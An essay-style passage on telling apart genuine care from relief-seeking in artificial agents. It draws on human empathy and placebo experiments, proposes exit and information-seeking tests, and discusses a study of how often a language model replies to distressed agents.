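Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, tested people, who already know how to help. Half of their 90 volunteers took a dummy pill that they believed was a strong painkiller. Each volunteer then made 75 choices about another person who was supposedly due to receive six painful shocks. They could rest, or squeeze a handgrip hard enough to spare that person one to five of the shocks. Those who took the pill chose to help less often when helping would spare only one shock, and squeezed less hard when they did help.

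It is less certain that the pill worked by dulling empathy. A statistical analysis attributed the drop in helping to how unpleasant the volunteers found the other person's pain, but the two groups did not show the expected difference in empathy. If dulling an agent's signal also removed only some of its helping, the rest would have to come from something else, such as habit or care.

### Letting the agent choose whether to know

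Suppose the agent comes to the closed door again, with an even chance that someone is crying behind it. It can look in or walk on. If its signal depends on its senses, walking on earns 0. If it looks in, half the time it will hear crying and lose two points, even if it leaves at once. Looking in therefore averages −1, so an agent that seeks relief should walk on.

An agent with a belief-based signal may look in for entirely selfish reasons, because it is still penalized for what it suspects if it walks on. Over a twenty-step scene, walking on earns −10, while looking in earns −3 on average if the agent's help is reliable. So looking in isn't good evidence that the agent cares, though refusing to look is evidence that it is seeking relief.

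The designer can learn more by varying whether the agent can help anyone it finds in distress. An agent that cares should look more often when it has a blanket than when it has no way to help. A curious agent would look equally often in both cases, and would also look behind doors where no one is ever in distress.

The designer can also vary the odds that the person is fine. In two of the experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), people were told that someone in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, then chose whether to receive an update. If empathetic people help in order to share the other person's joy, they should be keener on an update when good news is more likely, but the results did not fit that explanation. In the room, a relief-seeker with a signal based on its senses should look more readily when the person is probably fine, whereas an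 agent that cares and can help has most reason to look when the person probably isn't fine.

Another variation can catch some relief-seekers that a belief-based signal would otherwise hide. It puts two screens beside the door, one accurate and one that always reports that the person is fine. An agent prone to the motivated reasoning that Byrnes describes in *Social drives 1* would have a use for the second screen. An agent that cares would not, but neither would a relief-seeker that can't fool itself, so this variation would miss that kind of relief-seeker.

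### A fall from 95 to 20

Suppose the designer runs the exit test on the agent from the closed room, and it helps in 95 of 100 trials with the door closed but only 20 of 100 with the door open. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The result rules out a habit of fetching the blanket whenever the agent hears crying in that room, whatever else has changed. It also rules out care strong enough to keep the agent helping in most trials when it can leave without penalty.

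Relief-seeking is the obvious explanation, but at least three others remain:

- The open door changed how the room looks and sounds, and this disrupted a habit that depended on the old room.
- The agent likes the corridor, or explores any new place it can reach.
- The agent cares a little. In the closed room, care and relief together outweighed the effort of helping. Now it can get the relief by leaving, and care alone isn't enough.

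Two more sets of trials would help show why the agent leaves. In the first, the door is open and the person is calm. If the agent walks out in 80 of 100 trials, the corridor probably attracts it for reasons unrelated to crying. In the second, the door is open but a loudspeaker plays the crying just as loudly in the corridor. If the agent mostly stays in during the first set, and helping returns to about 90 of 100 trials in the second, it was almost certainly leaving to get away from the sound, though it might also care a little about the person.

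In the 20 trials where the agent still helped, it may have started nearer to the blanket than to the door, or facing away from the door. If the 100 trials came from 100 separately trained agents, the average could also hide two groups, as it did with the rats that opened the tube either regularly or almost never. Twenty agents that always help would be much more useful to find than one that helps a fifth of the time, because the designer could test those twenty further and train more like them.

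If helping had stayed at 95, that would have been weaker evidence of caring than it seems. The agent might care, but it might also have a strong habit of helping, keep receiving the penalty after it leaves, or not know that going through the door would bring relief.

The agent might also want approval. None of the four tests rules this out, since an agent that expects praise for kindness has a reason to stay, to look behind the door and to help a silent sufferer. Batson's group tested for the same motive in people in 1986. Participants read notes from a lonely student and could offer to spend time with her, and some believed that nobody would know if they declined. Those who empathised with her offered more time than the others, whether or not they thought anyone would know.

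The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sealed envelopes don't hide anything from God, so believers might still have expected punishment for refusing. A similar problem could arise with an AI system, because its developers can usually read its logs.

### A measurement in language models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) comes closest to an exit test in language models. Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between answering a struggling agent and continuing its own task, which needed nearly all of the 12 or so minutes the prompt gave it. The table shows how often it replied to each version of the other agent's message.

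| Distress in the message | What the other agent reported | Replies out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | steady progress | 2 (1.3%) |
| Mild | slow progress, but probably a way forward | 0 (0%) |
| Moderate | a long time without success, now regrouping | 1 (0.7%) |
| High | hours stuck, frustration and growing doubt | 142 (94.7%) |
| Extreme | completely stuck, exhausted and demoralised | 150 (100%) |

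The jump between moderate and high is odd if the model was responding to the amount of distress, because a separate model that rated the five messages for distress from 0 to 3 gave both versions a 2. The two do differ in how much the other agent seems to need help. An agent that is regrouping has some idea what to do next, and one that has been stuck for hours may not. The model could have been responding to an implied request for help.

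In a different setting, the same model monitored conversations in which one agent insulted another, and it could intervene or let the conversation continue. To test whether the model would intervene less when doing so left other conversations unreviewed, the study varied the number of those conversations and gave it in the prompt. The model always intervened when the number was 0 or 1. The rate fell to 68% at 10 conversations, 48% at 30 and 18% at 200.

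These figures come from only three of the six conversations tested. In the other three, the model intervened at least 80% of the time however much it had to give up, so the averages exaggerate how much the sacrifice mattered overall. The sacrifice also differed from what it took to leave the room, because the model gave up the chance to review other conversations, where someone else might have needed help. An agent that cared about everyone in the queue might well intervene less as that sacrifice grew. The decline is consistent with both relief-seeking and care, so it doesn't favour either.

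The model helped much less when it had more freedom. In a live version, it worked on a programming task and could read and post on a forum where another agent described its difficulties with a proof. It comforted or praised that agent in 15 of 100 runs and offered to help in 3. The short test had shown the model the message directly and given it only two buttons, one of them for replying.

The researchers describe all of this as apparent regard. They observed the models' behaviour but didn't establish its cause. They suggest it might come from a general aversion to text that sounds distressed, or from following human norms. Nothing in the study shows that an aversive signal trained the models to reply, or that replying gave them any relief.

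Researchers could adapt the four tests. The exit test could build on *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), which adds a message after one of the model's replies to ask whether it wants to leave the conversation, then deletes the question and answer before continuing. The question is also asked with the options reversed, because models can favour an option for its position. However, the model is told that its answer won't affect what happens next, so the method measures only what the model says it would do. A proper exit test would let the choice end the conversation, and would compare how often the model leaves distressed users with how often it leaves calm users whose problems are equally tedious.

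To test whether a model responds to suffering or only to signs of it, researchers could have one agent report a serious problem in flat language and another complain bitterly about a minor one. A model that is averse to distressed text should respond more to the bitter complaint.

Switching the signal off is harder. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could try suppressing the representation of distress and see whether the model still answers the other agent. They would have to check that the model could still tell the other agent was struggling, since a model that couldn't tell would have no reason to reply even if it cared.

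Researchers could run the last test on the live forum, because the model can learn about the other agent only by reading the posts. They could label some threads as probably containing bad news and record which threads the model opens, both when it has time to help and when it doesn't.
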